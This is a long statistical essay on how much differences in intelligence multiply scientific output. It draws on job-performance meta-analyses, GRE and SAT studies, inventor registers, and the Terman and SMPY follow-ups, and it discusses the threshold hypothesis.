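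Studies that use raw counts instead of logarithms will usually find smaller correlations, because a few very large values dominate. If output is lognormal, the correlation in the second case would be about 0.27 with raw counts instead of 0.4. Using 0.27 in the formula would give a multiplier that is too small.

A study of working scientists gives a multiplier per SD of ability among scientists. If that SD is 10 IQ points instead of 15, r is 0.2 and s is 1, then a 10-point difference multiplies output by 1.22 and a 15-point difference multiplies it by 1.35.

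The four-SD figures are extrapolations. Four SDs above an IQ of 130 is 190, a score that only one person in a billion would reach on a normal curve, so no study can check whether the line stays straight that far. The derivation also doesn't establish that r measures a causal effect. If scientists with higher scores also had better mentors, e^(r × s) includes the benefit of the mentors.

### Why returns depend on difficulty

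A single multiplier also hides differences between problems. The one-parameter logistic model, which test makers use to analyse questions, makes this clear. If θ is a person's ability and b is a problem's difficulty on the same scale, the chance of solving it is

e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

This is the same S-shaped curve that process overlap theory uses for each domain. One unit on this scale need not equal one SD.

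A person has a 1.8% chance of solving a very hard problem, four units above her ability. One more unit of ability raises that to 4.7%, or 2.6 times as much. For an easy problem, three units below her ability, the same improvement raises her chance only from 95% to 98%.

The effect on her record depends on her mix of problems. Suppose she attempts ninety of the easy problems and ten of the very hard ones. The extra unit would raise her expected number of solutions from about 86 to 89, a gain of 3%, but her expected number of very hard solutions would rise from 0.18 to 0.47, a factor of about 2.6. Ability would therefore appear to have a large effect in a study that counted major discoveries but very little in one that counted papers.

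Many easy steps can also add up to a hard problem. Suppose a proof has fifty steps, any mistake ruins it, and a researcher has a 95% chance of getting each step right. She would complete the proof 8% of the time. If her chance per step rose to 98%, she would complete it 36% of the time. Small improvements in reliability could therefore make long arguments or complicated experiments much more likely to succeed, unless she can check and repair each step as she goes.

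For problems far beyond someone's ability, each extra unit of ability (θ) multiplies the chance of success by almost e, so the curve is nearly exponential. It flattens once success becomes likely. Very able minds would soon gain little more from today's easy problems, and further gains would have to come from harder ones. The model doesn't specify how many harder problems there are or how much solving them is worth. Some problems may also depend on missing data or equipment rather than on reasoning, and raising θ would not solve those.

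### The far tail

A modest rise in average ability greatly increases the number of people with very high ability. On a normal curve, 0.135% of people score more than three SDs above the mean. If everyone gains one SD, the same score is only two SDs above the new mean, and 2.275% of people exceed it, about 17 times as many as before.

| Old mark | Share before | Share after a one-SD gain | Ratio |
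|---|---|---|---|
| +2 SD | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7 |
| +3 SD | 0.135% | 2.3% | 17 |
| +4 SD | 0.0032% | 0.135% | 43 |

The 17-fold increase in people above the mark matters for total output only if they can do something that others can't. If everyone could do research and each SD multiplied output by 1.5, total output would rise to exactly 1.5 times its old level, including the work of all the new people at the top. If only people above the old +3 SD mark could do research, and the newcomers found posts and equipment, total output would rise about 18-fold, almost entirely because more people would qualify. These ratios are also sensitive to the shape of the curve, and reference samples contain too few people at +4 SD to check it.

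### Cumulative advantage

Scientific output can be skewed even if ability isn't. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 authors listed in *Chemical Abstracts* between 1907 and 1916. As Wang and Barabási recount, the number of authors with N papers was roughly proportional to 1/N². At that rate, for every hundred authors with one paper, there would be 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten.

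Cumulative advantage could produce a pattern like this among equally able people. The sociologist Robert Merton described a version of it in 1968 as the Matthew effect, in which eminent scientists receive more credit than unknown ones for similar work. Suppose two equally able scientists each start with one grant, and each new grant goes to one of them with probability proportional to the number each already holds. After many rounds, every split of the total is equally likely, so in about one run in five, one scientist ends up with more than nine times as many grants as the other.

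The exact shape of the distribution isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. Lotka's formula is a power law, whereas Shockley's model predicts a lognormal. Wang and Barabási note that Lotka had too little data to tell the two apart. A database of more than three million authors fits a lognormal well, but success that grows by random percentages can also produce a lognormal, even if everyone has the same ability.

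Luck that is unrelated to ability doesn't bias the multiplier. It increases s, the spread of log output, but lowers r in the same proportion, so r × s stays the same. Cumulative advantage biases the multiplier upward when ability influences who gets early success. A slightly abler student may win the first fellowship, which leads to a better laboratory and therefore more papers. The measured multiplier then includes the effect of the laboratory. If every student became abler by the same amount, there would be no more fellowships or good laboratories than before, so total output would rise by less than the multiplier implies.

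### Luck and the Q-model

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to separate luck from lasting differences between scientists. They mainly studied 2,887 physicists but also included scientists in other fields, according to EASE's digest *Evolution of impact and productivity* (2017). They measured each paper's impact by how many citations it had ten years after publication.

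Researchers found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in her sequence of papers. Scientists tend to publish their most-cited work in the first twenty years of their careers because they write most of their papers then. The same pattern appeared when the researchers shuffled the citation counts within each career but kept the publication dates fixed.

They then tested a model in which all scientists draw the impact of their papers from the same distribution, so that they differ only in how many papers they write. It reproduced the random timing but failed in other ways. In particular, it couldn't properly explain why scientists whose other papers were highly cited also had the most successful top papers. Sinatra and colleagues therefore gave each scientist a constant, Q:

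citations = Q × p

where p is the luck of the individual paper. The variance of the logarithm was 0.93 for p, 0.21 for Q and 0.33 for the number of papers. Luck therefore accounts for about 82% of the variance in log citations between single papers. Over a career it matters much less, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. A scientist one SD above average in log Q gets about 1.6 times as many citations per paper.

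The formula in *Author Impact* (2020) shows that Q is just a rescaled average of a scientist's log citations. Sinatra and colleagues interpreted Q as the ability to use available knowledge, but it could equally reflect a fashionable subfield, a famous university or well-connected co-authors.

Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, showed that similar patterns can arise without any role for talent. In his simulation, 1,000 scientists each have 25 papers, and new papers mostly copy citations from recent ones. The chance of copying a citation rises with the logarithm of the cited author's total citations. In over half the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If every paper had the same prospects, that would happen about 0.2% of the time. Simkin also argued that Sinatra and colleagues had averaged the wrong way round when drawing one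 of the luck-only model's curves. When he drew the curve both ways with his own simulated data, the Q-model still fitted better, but its advantage was much smaller with the corrected curve.

There is good evidence that scientists copy citations. Simkin mentions a made-up reference in a publisher's template that collected 400 citations. But his simulation shows only that copying could produce the pattern. All of its papers appear at the start, so it doesn't model careers and can't test the random timing. Sinatra and colleagues also found that papers published after a scientist's biggest success were cited about as often as those published before it, which counts against any theory in which fame strongly boosts later work. Simkin conceded that citations aren't completely random, since 27% of the winners of the Abel Prize, a leading mathematics award, were among the most-cited 0.93% of mathematicians.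 Q probably reflects some real differences in the quality of scientists' work, along with reputation and field.

Neither study measured intelligence, but the variances in the Q-model suggest a realistic value for s. The lasting part of log total citations, which combines Q with the number of papers, has an SD of about 0.85 after allowing for the tendency of high-Q scientists to publish more. Among these physicists, a correlation of 0.2 between ability and that quantity would imply a multiplier of 1.2 per SD of ability, a correlation of 0.4 would imply 1.4, and a perfect correlation would imply 2.3 at most.

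## Correlations between test scores and research performance

The multiplier formula converts a gain in ability into a gain in output using the correlation between the two. Most evidence on such correlations comes from ordinary jobs, because psychologists have tested far more employees than scientists.

### Job performance

In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised 85 years of research on predicting job performance. They estimated a correlation of 0.51 between scores on tests of general mental ability and later job performance, measured mostly by supervisors' ratings. Sackett (2023) points out that the observed correlation averaged 0.28. Schmidt and Hunter reached 0.51 by correcting for the unreliability of the ratings and for range restriction, since employers had already turned away many low scorers.

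The usual correction for range restriction is

corrected r = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

where r is the observed correlation and U is the SD of scores in the full group divided by the SD in the selected group. If r is 0.10 and the full population's SD is twice the sample's, the corrected value is 0.20/√1.03, or about 0.20. For small correlations the formula does little more than multiply r by U. A correlation of zero stays at zero, however large U is.

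Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that psychologists, themselves included, had been using values of U that were too large. The applicant SD needed to calculate U usually comes from studies that tested people before the employer chose among them. If an employer hires the top half of applicants purely on their test scores, the SD falls to 0.60 of its original value, and U is 1.67. But many studies test people who already have the job and were hired another way, such as by interview. Hiring by interview reduces the SD of test scores only to the extent that the interview favours people who would do well on the test. Sackett and colleagues found no common selection method that correlated with ability tests at more than about 0.5. At correlations up to 0.5, the SD stays at 0.90 or more of its original value unless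 the employer hires fewer than one applicant in ten.

The corrected correlation depends heavily on U, the ratio of the standard deviation of test scores among all applicants to that among the people selected. An observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.40 if U is 1.67, but only 0.27 if U is 1.1. Sackett and colleagues cut most of the older estimates by 0.10 to 0.20. They estimated 0.31 for general mental ability, below the 0.42 for structured interviews. A later meta-analysis led by Sackett, limited to studies from this century, gave a corrected figure of about 0.22 for general mental ability.

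Other specialists reject the revision. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* argues that range restriction also lowers correlations among current employees, so researchers should correct for it, and that the validity of ability tests is not much lower than the traditional figure. Another critic objected that the revision ignored job complexity, although older meta-analyses had found higher validities in complex work. Sackett and colleagues seem to be right about the algebra, which they checked with a simulation of a million cases. It is still uncertain how strongly employers' methods favoured high scorers in the old studies, because few of those studies recorded it. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* starts from the lower figure, but researchers have not agreed on a number to replace 0.51. In 2026 a careful reader could still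 defend any value from about 0.2 to 0.5.

Research is complex work, so these figures imply that ability probably matters to it. But they are a poor guide to the size of the effect, because they are correlations with supervisors' ratings rather than with output. Andrew Vinchur and colleagues found in 1998 that salespeople's general ability correlated at 0.40 with their supervisors' ratings and at 0.04 with how much they sold. Ratings also compress large differences. A supervisor with a five-point scale can't record that one physicist publishes fifty times as fast as another, as some in Shockley's laboratories did. So even a well-established validity coefficient for ratings wouldn't give us the correlation with log output used in the formula.

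### Tested samples of scientists

The psychologist Anne Roe gave short verbal, spatial and mathematical tests to 64 eminent American scientists, in work that she published in 1953. Their median verbal score was equivalent to an IQ of about 166. The lowest verbal scores, in the 120s, came from two experimental physicists. The groups had quite different strengths:

| Group | Verbal | Spatial | Mathematical |
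|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical physicists | 64.2 | 13.8 | not comparable |
| Experimental physicists | 46.6 | 11.7 | not comparable |
| Biologists | 56.6 | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| Psychologists | 57.7 | 11.3 | 15.6 |
| Anthropologists | 61.1 | 8.2 | 9.2 |

These are raw scores, so they can't be compared across columns. The physicists have no mathematical scores because the few who took the test solved almost every problem. The anthropologists came second on the verbal test and last on the other two, so a single number would have hidden much of how they differed from the biologists.

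The IQ equivalents are less trustworthy than the raw marks. The best mathematical score converts to an IQ of 194, far beyond what any reference sample can support. Roe also chose her scientists because they had succeeded. Her results suggest that people who reach the top of science usually have very high scores, but not how likely someone with such a score is to get there.

John Gibson and Phyllis Light gave the standard Wechsler adult test to men under 35 who held posts in Cambridge University's science departments. Gibson (1970), in *Biological Aspects of a High Socio-Economic Group*, reported that their average IQ was 126.5, with an SD of 6.3 and a range from 110 to 141. This average is 40 points below Roe's median, probably more because the tests differed than because the scientists did.

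Gibson and Light concluded in 1967 that IQ is unrelated to success as a scientist above a threshold that varies by discipline. The psychologist R. E. Rawles noted in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that their sample contained 131 people and that its "social scientists" were ten men from the economics and politics faculty. A more serious problem is that everyone in the sample had already obtained a post at Cambridge.

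The figures also fit badly with a simple threshold at 110. If Cambridge had picked its scientists at random from everyone with an IQ above 110, their average would have been about 119. If IQ was normally distributed among both the scientists and the general population, a man with an IQ of 130 was about twenty times as likely to hold one of these posts as a man with an IQ of 115. The same calculation shows no further increase above about 132, but perhaps only thirty of the scientists scored that high, and the result depends heavily on the tails of the distributions.

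This is a large difference in entry, but IQ can't explain all of it. More than 87% of the scientists came from non-manual families, at a time when about 64% of the British population was in the manual classes. Gibson also tested 52 of the scientists' brothers, whose average IQ was 121.7, only about five points below the scientists' average. So many men from similar homes, with fairly similar scores, went into other work. However, only about half of the living brothers took the test.

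Studies that compare scientists with one another have mostly found weak correlations between test scores and research performance. Alan Bayer and John Folger (1966) found practically no correlation between the IQs of biochemists with recent doctorates and citations to their work. Jonathan and Stephen Cole reported a similar result for academic scientists in *Social Stratification in Science* (1973) and argued that IQ differences among people with doctorates do little to explain who succeeds.

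*Admissions Test Scores as Predictors of Career Achievement in Psychology* (Schrader, 1978) reviews other early studies, which had mixed results. Lindsey Harmon followed 355 people who had applied for science fellowships in 1948 and obtained ratings of their achievements in 1959. Quantitative and subject-knowledge scores correlated with the ratings at 0.21 to 0.28, but verbal scores didn't correlate significantly. Among the 136 applicants who had not won a fellowship, none of the correlations was significant. Donald Taylor found that ratings of research scientists' creativity and productivity were significantly related to scores on a test of mechanical comprehension, but not to scores on a difficult verbal test.

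*IQ Correlates with High Eminence* (Walberg, Rasher and Hase, 1978) reported a higher correlation, 0.33, in a sample of 282 eminent people that included scientists, artists and soldiers. It compared their estimated IQs with how much encyclopedias wrote about them and how often encyclopedias cited them. But the IQ estimates came from biographies, and biographers have more reason to collect stories of childhood brilliance about very famous people, so the correlation would probably be positive even if IQ had no effect on eminence.

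### Admissions tests and later output

Applicants to American graduate schools have long taken the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which has verbal and quantitative tests as well as optional subject tests. Its scores correlate strongly with IQ, so they offer a way to study many more scientists. Schrader found scores for 215 psychologists who had earned doctorates in 1963–64, either on the GRE or on the SAT, a test for college applicants. He then counted citations to their work from 1972 to 1975 and their publications from about 1967 to 1975. The correlations were these:

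| Test | Citations | Citations, allowing for department | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT verbal | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| SAT mathematical | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| GRE verbal | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| GRE quantitative | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| GRE subject test | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The subject test was the best predictor. It measures what students have learned in college, so a high score reflects interest and effort as well as ability.

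Schrader also ranked the psychologists by citations and converted the ranks to a bell curve, which is close to taking logarithms. The resulting scores correlated 0.30 with the verbal GRE and 0.24 with the quantitative GRE. The upper half of the citation counts suggests that their logarithms had an SD of about 1.6, which gives a multiplier of roughly 1.5 to 1.6 per SD of GRE score. Adjusting for the quality of the department where each person trained reduces the multiplier to about 1.3. This adjustment removes the benefit of good training, but also part of any real effect of ability, since abler students get into better departments.

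Psychologists with quantitative scores below 500 averaged 26 citations, those with scores from 500 to 690 averaged 21, and those with 700 or more averaged 81. The top group also published twice as many papers as the others. This pattern is the opposite of the threshold hypothesis, because all of the advantage appears at the top. But the top group had only 27 members, and their citation counts had a standard deviation of 110, so a few highly cited people could account for much of the advantage.

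A 2001 meta-analysis by Nathan Kuncel, Sarah Hezlett and Deniz Ones combined 1,753 samples with more than 82,000 graduate students. After correction, GRE scores correlated with first-year grades at 0.34 to 0.45. Their correlations with research productivity were much lower, about 0.1 for the verbal and quantitative tests and 0.2 for the subject tests. Correlations with citation counts were around 0.2. Kuncel and Hezlett defended admissions tests as predictors again in 2007, but the evidence is stronger for coursework than for research.

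Two studies of biomedical graduate students found no relation between GRE scores and research output. Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School*, followed 683 students at Vanderbilt University. GRE scores helped to predict first-semester grades, but not who would finish the doctorate, how long it would take, or how many first-author papers a student would publish. Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017), in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, divided 280 students at the University of North Carolina into four groups by publication record, from no papers to three or more first-author papers. Average GRE scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

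These results are weaker evidence against an effect than they look. Only 271 of the Vanderbilt students had publication data. The reported p-value of 0.62 implies a correlation of about 0.03, positive or negative, with a margin of error of about 0.12, so the true correlation in this group could be as high as 0.15. If the standard deviation of test scores were twice as large among all potential students, a correlation of 0.15 in this group would correspond to 0.29 in that wider pool.

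The output measure was also narrow. Students at Vanderbilt had published an average of 1.8 first-author papers by the time they finished, with an SD of only 1.1. The North Carolina programmes require one or two such papers for the degree, so a student's count depends partly on that rule. The supervisor's choice of project probably matters a good deal too. Schrader counted citations about a decade after the doctorate, which gave careers more time to diverge.

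*Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* objected in 2022 that these programmes had few low scorers. It also notes that a quantitative score of 723 out of 800 was only at about the 65th percentile. Roughly a third of all test takers therefore fell within the top 77 points, so the test could hardly distinguish a very good mathematician from an exceptional one.

Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability*, tried to avoid the shortage of low scorers by studying a Vanderbilt programme that ignored GRE scores in admissions. Its students' scores ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile. The researchers again found no association between GRE scores and success. However, the study had 28 students, according to *Performance measures of racially underrepresented Ph.D. students in biomedical sciences*. With so few students, a correlation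 has to exceed about 0.37 to be statistically significant, so the study would usually miss an effect as large as the ones Schrader found.

### Selection on ability and drive together

A programme that ignores test scores still selects its students somehow, and that selection can weaken the correlation between ability and research output. Suppose ability and drive are unrelated in the population and each correlates at 0.3 with later output. A programme then admits the 10% of people with the highest sum of the two. Students admitted with modest ability must have a lot of drive, so ability and drive correlate at −0.71 among those admitted. The correlation between ability and output falls from 0.3 to 0.07.

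The range restriction formula doesn't correct this. The SD of ability among the admitted students is 76% of its original value, so U is about 1.3 and the formula raises the correlation only from 0.07 to 0.09. The formula assumes that the programme selected on the test score alone. If drive correlated with output at 0.5 instead of 0.3, the correlation between ability and output among the admitted students would be −0.05, even though greater ability would still make each of them more productive in this example.

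Hidden effects of this kind are plausible in science, because a low scorer who gets into a good programme usually has other strengths. But that doesn't make every null result evidence for a large effect. To estimate the hidden effect, a researcher would need to measure drive and the other qualities that the programme considered, preferably in rejected applicants too. The biomedical studies neither measured these qualities nor included rejected applicants.

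Apart from the problem with U that Sackett and colleagues identified, correction can go too far because the formula assumes that the relation is a straight line with the same scatter throughout. Correcting a correlation of 0.10 among the Cambridge scientists to the general population's SD of 15 would raise it to 0.23. This would estimate how well IQ would predict output if people with an IQ of 85 also held posts at Cambridge. If they couldn't do the work at all, the relation wouldn't be a straight line and the estimate would mean little.

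Correcting for range restriction mostly changes the unit in which the multiplier is expressed. When the correction's assumptions hold, each extra IQ point adds the same amount to log output in a group with a narrow range of scores as in one with a wide range. A researcher who has already converted the result to 15-point units would therefore count the same adjustment twice by also correcting the correlation.

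### Tests of scientific reasoning

The psychologist Robert Sternberg blames the tests. He argues that the best predictor of how well people will reason about science is how well they do it now. His tests ask students to suggest alternative explanations for an observation, design experiments, and find flaws in conclusions. In one question, a child cries whenever her nanny collects her from nursery school, and an observer decides that the two must have a poor relationship. Students get a point for each plausible alternative explanation.

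*The Relation of Scientific Creativity and Evaluation of Scientific Impact* (2020) describes three studies in which students took these tests along with two seven-minute tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. One asked for the next number in a series and the other for the odd one out among sets of letters. The correlations with total scientific reasoning varied considerably:

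| Study | Number series | Letter sets |
|---|---|---|
| First (59 students) | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Second (54 students) | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Third | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Only the two correlations in the third study were statistically significant. In the first study, scientific reasoning correlated much more strongly (0.49) with a task in which students designed a study of their own choice.

In 2025 Sternberg's group tested another 75 undergraduates and asked them to design important studies of adolescent depression, face masks and climate policy. Scores on this task correlated with the three reasoning tests at 0.24 to 0.53 but not significantly with the fluid intelligence tests. Students who read more scientific articles did better at designing studies and finding flaws, so training probably accounts for some of the differences in scores.

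Sternberg takes this as evidence that scientific reasoning is largely separate from what conventional tests measure. That may be partly true, but the students attended a selective university. Their mathematical SAT scores averaged 749, with an SD of 68, compared with about 114 nationally, and this narrower range would have lowered the correlations. The correlations with fluid intelligence also rose when the researchers put their reasoning questions in multiple-choice form, so the reasoning and design tasks may correlate partly because both reward students who write full answers.

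Nobody has followed the students in these studies to find out whether those who thought of more explanations for the crying child later published more or better research. Sternberg's tests may predict scientific output better than the GRE does, but so far there is more evidence on the GRE.

### Population registers

Some national records cover nearly everyone, including people who never applied to graduate school, so using them avoids most of the selection that complicates studies of scientists. The records usually count patents and are more useful for identifying who becomes an inventor than for comparing inventors.

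Finland tests the cognitive ability of its military conscripts, who include most young men. Philippe Aghion, Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues linked these scores to patents and to data on the men's parents in *The Social Origins of Inventors* (2017). Men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors, and IQ had a larger effect on becoming an inventor than on becoming a doctor or lawyer. Part of this effect came through education, because men with higher scores studied for longer.

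Aghion and colleagues also compared brothers close in age and still found a relation between IQ and invention. This is stronger evidence for an effect of ability than anything in the samples of scientists, because family income and parents' education can't explain why one brother invents and the other doesn't. The brothers could still differ in other ways, such as how much they enjoyed school.

*Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), by Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues, linked American patent records to tax records and, for children in New York City, to school test scores. Children who did well in mathematics at about age eight were more likely to hold patents as adults, with the steepest increase among the highest scorers. English scores added almost nothing to the prediction once mathematics scores were taken into account. The effect of an intelligence-raising treatment on the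 number of inventors might therefore depend on which abilities it improved.

High mathematics scores raised a child's chances of becoming an inventor far more when the family was well off. Children with parents in the top 1% of incomes were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families. Differences in early mathematics scores explained less than a third of the gap in invention rates between children from richer and poorer families. In Finland, parental income also made some difference to whether men became inventors when they had the same IQ and equally educated parents, but much less than the raw figures suggest.

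These large effects are compatible with small correlations because inventors are rare. Suppose that 1% of children who score in the top 5% become inventors, compared with 0.1% of the rest. The top scorers are then ten times as likely to become inventors, yet the correlation between being a top scorer and being an inventor is only 0.05. A reader who relied on that correlation would badly underestimate how much ability affects the chance of becoming an inventor.

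### Personality, interests and family background

In ordinary jobs, ability tests still predict performance better than most measures of personality and interests. Sackett and colleagues' revised estimates of the correlation with job performance are 0.31 for ability, 0.24 for vocational interests and 0.19 for conscientiousness. The comparison is less clear within science, where everyone has already passed many tests of ability.

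Gregory Feist's 1998 meta-analysis of personality in scientists and artists found that creative people tend to be more open to new experiences, self-confident, driven, dominant, hostile and impulsive. Some of these traits may help people pursue unpopular ideas, but confidence and dominance could also be results of success, and a psychologist who tests famous scientists in middle age can't easily tell which came first.

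Early research activity is another predictor. *The Relationship of Scientific Creativity in the Biological Sciences to Predoctoral Accomplishments* reports a survey of 335 American biologists. Those who published more tended to have been productive before their doctorates, excelled in their early scientific work, and become interested in science when young. The biologists were recalling their own pasts, and successful ones may remember more early promise. Even so, completing some research demonstrates ability, interest and persistence together, which no short test does.

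Letters of recommendation may draw on the same information. GRE scores and grades didn't distinguish the productive students from the others at North Carolina, but Hall and colleagues found that referees' ratings did to some extent. On a scale where 1 is the best rating, students with three or more first-author papers averaged 1.60, and students who were only co-authors averaged 1.93. The difference between the most productive students and those with no papers was smaller and not statistically significant. Most referees had supervised the student's earlier research, so they had presumably seen how the student reacted when an experiment failed.

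Where a scientist trained also predicts her research record about as well as her test scores do. In Schrader's data, the quality of a psychologist's doctoral department correlated at 0.44 with the ranked citation measure, compared with 0.47 for the GRE subject test and 0.30 for the verbal test. Good departments choose able students, train them better and give them useful contacts, and correlations alone can't separate these effects.

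Family and neighbourhood influence whether people consider invention. Bell and colleagues found that children who grew up around inventors were more likely to become inventors, often in the same technology. Girls were more likely to invent in a particular field if they grew up near women who had done so, but not if they grew up near men who had. General ability can't easily explain such specific effects.

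Bell and colleagues calculated that the United States would have about four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from low-income families invented at the same rate as white men from high-income families. The increase would come from more people becoming inventors, without any change in test scores. The fourfold figure is an upper estimate of the benefit to innovation, since the new inventors might make less valuable inventions or compete for the same laboratories and funding.

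## Long follow-ups of people who scored very high when young

Registers like those in Finland and the United States cover nearly everyone, but school and army tests often don't distinguish very able people from exceptional ones. Several researchers have therefore looked for children and teenagers with extremely high scores and followed them for decades. Because they were tested before their careers began, later success can't have raised their scores, as it may have when psychologists estimated famous people's IQs from their biographies.

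These follow-ups also provide the best tests of the threshold hypothesis, the idea that extra intelligence stops mattering for creative achievement at around IQ 120. Psychologists first applied it to creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for a brick, and later extended it to careers. Taken literally, it means that a chemist with an IQ of 150 has no better prospects than one with an IQ of 125. People often make the weaker claim that drive, training and luck matter more than extra IQ points once someone is clever enough. That could be true even if the literal version is false. The AI researcher François Chollet relies on a version of the threshold hypothesis in his arguments about minds beyond the human range.

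### Terman's missed laureates

Lewis Terman, the psychologist who developed the Stanford-Binet test, began following 1,528 bright children in the early 1920s. Most had scored about 140 or more on his test. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but two boys he tested and turned away did. William Shockley, who later proposed the hurdle model of scientific productivity, shared the physics prize in 1956, and Luis Alvarez won it in 1968. People often cite this as evidence that IQ has little to do with great science.

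The lack of laureates in Terman's sample is very weak evidence that IQ doesn't matter, because Nobel Prizes are rare. Suppose one American in a million won a science Nobel, and every winner came from the top 1% in IQ. The rate within the top 1% would then be one in 10,000, and the 1,528 children in the sample would produce 0.15 laureates on average. The chance of none would be about 86%, even with IQ mattering so much.

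The two misses aren't very surprising either. If scores from two sittings of Terman's test correlated at 0.9, a boy whose average over many sittings would be 145 had about a one-in-seven chance of scoring below the cutoff of 140 on any one sitting. Also, about 23 times as many people have an IQ between 120 and 140 as have one above 140, so even if each person above 140 were ten times as likely to become a laureate, the lower group would still produce more than twice as many.

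Shockley and Alvarez show that a great physicist need not score 140 as a child, though few psychologists would claim otherwise. We can't tell from their cases whether a child who scores 140 has better prospects than one who scores 125.

Terman's sample is more useful for comparing generations. Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues (2006), in *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, list the shares who earned doctorates in three American studies of children from roughly the top 1% of ability:

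| Study | Started | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terman's study | 1920 | 27% | 4% |
| Project Talent (subset) | 1960 | 30% | 5% |
| Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, first two cohorts | 1970s | 28% | 24% |

The men's rate hardly changed in half a century, while the women's rose sixfold. Universities and employers had become much more open to women, and women's own plans had changed, so a girl with the same test score had a much higher chance of a research career. Any difference in ability between the girls of the 1920s and those of the 1970s was too small to explain the rise.

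### The SAT at age twelve

The psychologist Julian Stanley started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) at Johns Hopkins University around 1972. The best 1% of twelve-year-olds all get nearly full marks on an ordinary school test, so Stanley gave them the SAT, which most Americans take at about 17 when they apply to college. Their scores spread out almost as widely as those of the college applicants. Many of the questions use mathematics that a twelve-year-old hasn't met in class, so a high score requires either unusual reasoning or a lot of learning outside school.

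Differences at the top of a group can be very large. Lubinski and his co-workers recall that Francis Galton studied marks in Cambridge University's mathematics examination, which lasted five and a half hours a day for eight days. It was not unusual for the gap between first and second place to be as big as the gap between second and fortieth.

SMPY's researchers have followed more than 5,000 people identified between 1972 and 1997. In 2005, Jonathan Wai, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow compared the top and bottom quarters on the mathematical SAT among 1,975 members of the 1970s cohorts. By age 33, the top quarter had earned significantly more doctorates in mathematics and science and held significantly more patents. They also more often had tenured posts at the 50 highest-ranked American universities.

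If the scores in this group followed a normal curve, the average score in the top quarter was only about 0.7 SD, or 11 IQ points, above the average in the bottom quarter. Both quarters were well above IQ 130, so if intelligence literally stopped mattering above a threshold of 120, their outcomes should not differ.

*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) followed 1,586 people from the top 1% for more than 25 years and grouped them by highest degree. Within each group (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), the share with at least one patent or scientific publication rose with the SAT score from before age 13. This answers part of the objection that higher scorers produced more patents because of their degrees from better graduate programmes, rather than because of their ability.

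Comparing people with the same degree probably understates the effect of ability, because lower scorers who finish a doctorate tend to have more drive. The higher scorers were still more likely to publish or patent. But doctorates come from both strong and weak departments, so the comparison doesn't fully control for the quality of education.

SMPY's *Principal Publications on Key Topics* (2022), published on its own website, lists these papers under the heading "Ability Threshold Hypothesis: Falsified". The heading seems right about the literal hypothesis, at least for mathematical ability and thresholds near 120. The weaker claim is still open, because a higher score can improve someone's chances but matter less than whether she wants to do research at all.

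### One in 10,000

SMPY's highest-scoring cohort consists of people who scored at least 700 on the mathematical SAT or at least 630 on the verbal SAT before age 13. About one child in 10,000 does this well. Lubinski and colleagues surveyed 286 men and 94 women from this cohort at an average age of 33.6 and compared them with 586 people who had entered leading American doctoral programmes in engineering, mathematics and physical science in or shortly before 1992.

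| | One in 10,000 | Graduate students |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate (including law and medicine), men | 51.7% | 79.7% |
| Doctorate (including law and medicine), women | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| At least one patent | 14.5% | 26.6% |
| At least one patent, mathematical qualifiers only | 19.0% | 26.6% |

The comparison favors the graduate students, who had already chosen research and won a place in graduate school. Even so, the two groups were about equally likely to hold tenured or tenure-track posts at the top 50 universities. Among those who did, 21.7% of the high scorers were already full professors, compared with 6.5% of the former graduate students.

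The patents support the weaker version of the threshold claim. The graduate students also had very high test scores, averaging 736 to 750 out of 800 on the quantitative GRE, but most were probably not at the one-in-10,000 level. They still patented more than people SMPY had picked for an extraordinary score at twelve. Many of the high scorers had become lawyers, doctors or executives, whose work is less likely to lead to patents. Knowing that someone has joined a good engineering programme seems at least as useful for predicting whether they will invent as knowing that they were a prodigy.

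Records from a similar talent search, run by a group at Duke University, let researchers check whether SMPY's results were a fluke. According to the Vanderbilt Kennedy Center, 37% of 259 people who met the one-in-10,000 standard at Duke earned doctorates, 7.5% earned tenure as professors and 9% held a patent by age 40. These rates are clearly below SMPY's but well above those for American adults overall, of whom about 1% have a doctorate and a similar share hold a patent.

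We can use the doctorates to get a rough multiplier per SD. About 26% of SMPY's first two cohorts, from the top 1%, earned doctorates, compared with about 52% of its one-in-10,000 group. On a normal curve, the average member of the top 1% is 2.7 SDs above the population mean, and the average member of the top 0.01% is 4.0 SDs above it. The rate therefore doubled over 1.3 SDs. If each SD multiplies the rate by the same factor, that factor is

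2^(1/1.3) ≈ 1.7

With Duke's 37% in place of SMPY's 52%, it would be about 1.3.

This calculation assumes that the normal curve holds this far from the average, that "doctorate" means the same thing in every survey, and that the groups differed only in ability. It also treats a single SAT score as if it were g. Some people with exceptional scores were lucky that day, so the real gap in ability was probably smaller than 1.3 SDs, which would make the multiplier per SD of real ability larger. The multiplier also can't stay constant at ever higher levels of ability, since another 1.3 SDs would give 104% of people a doctorate.

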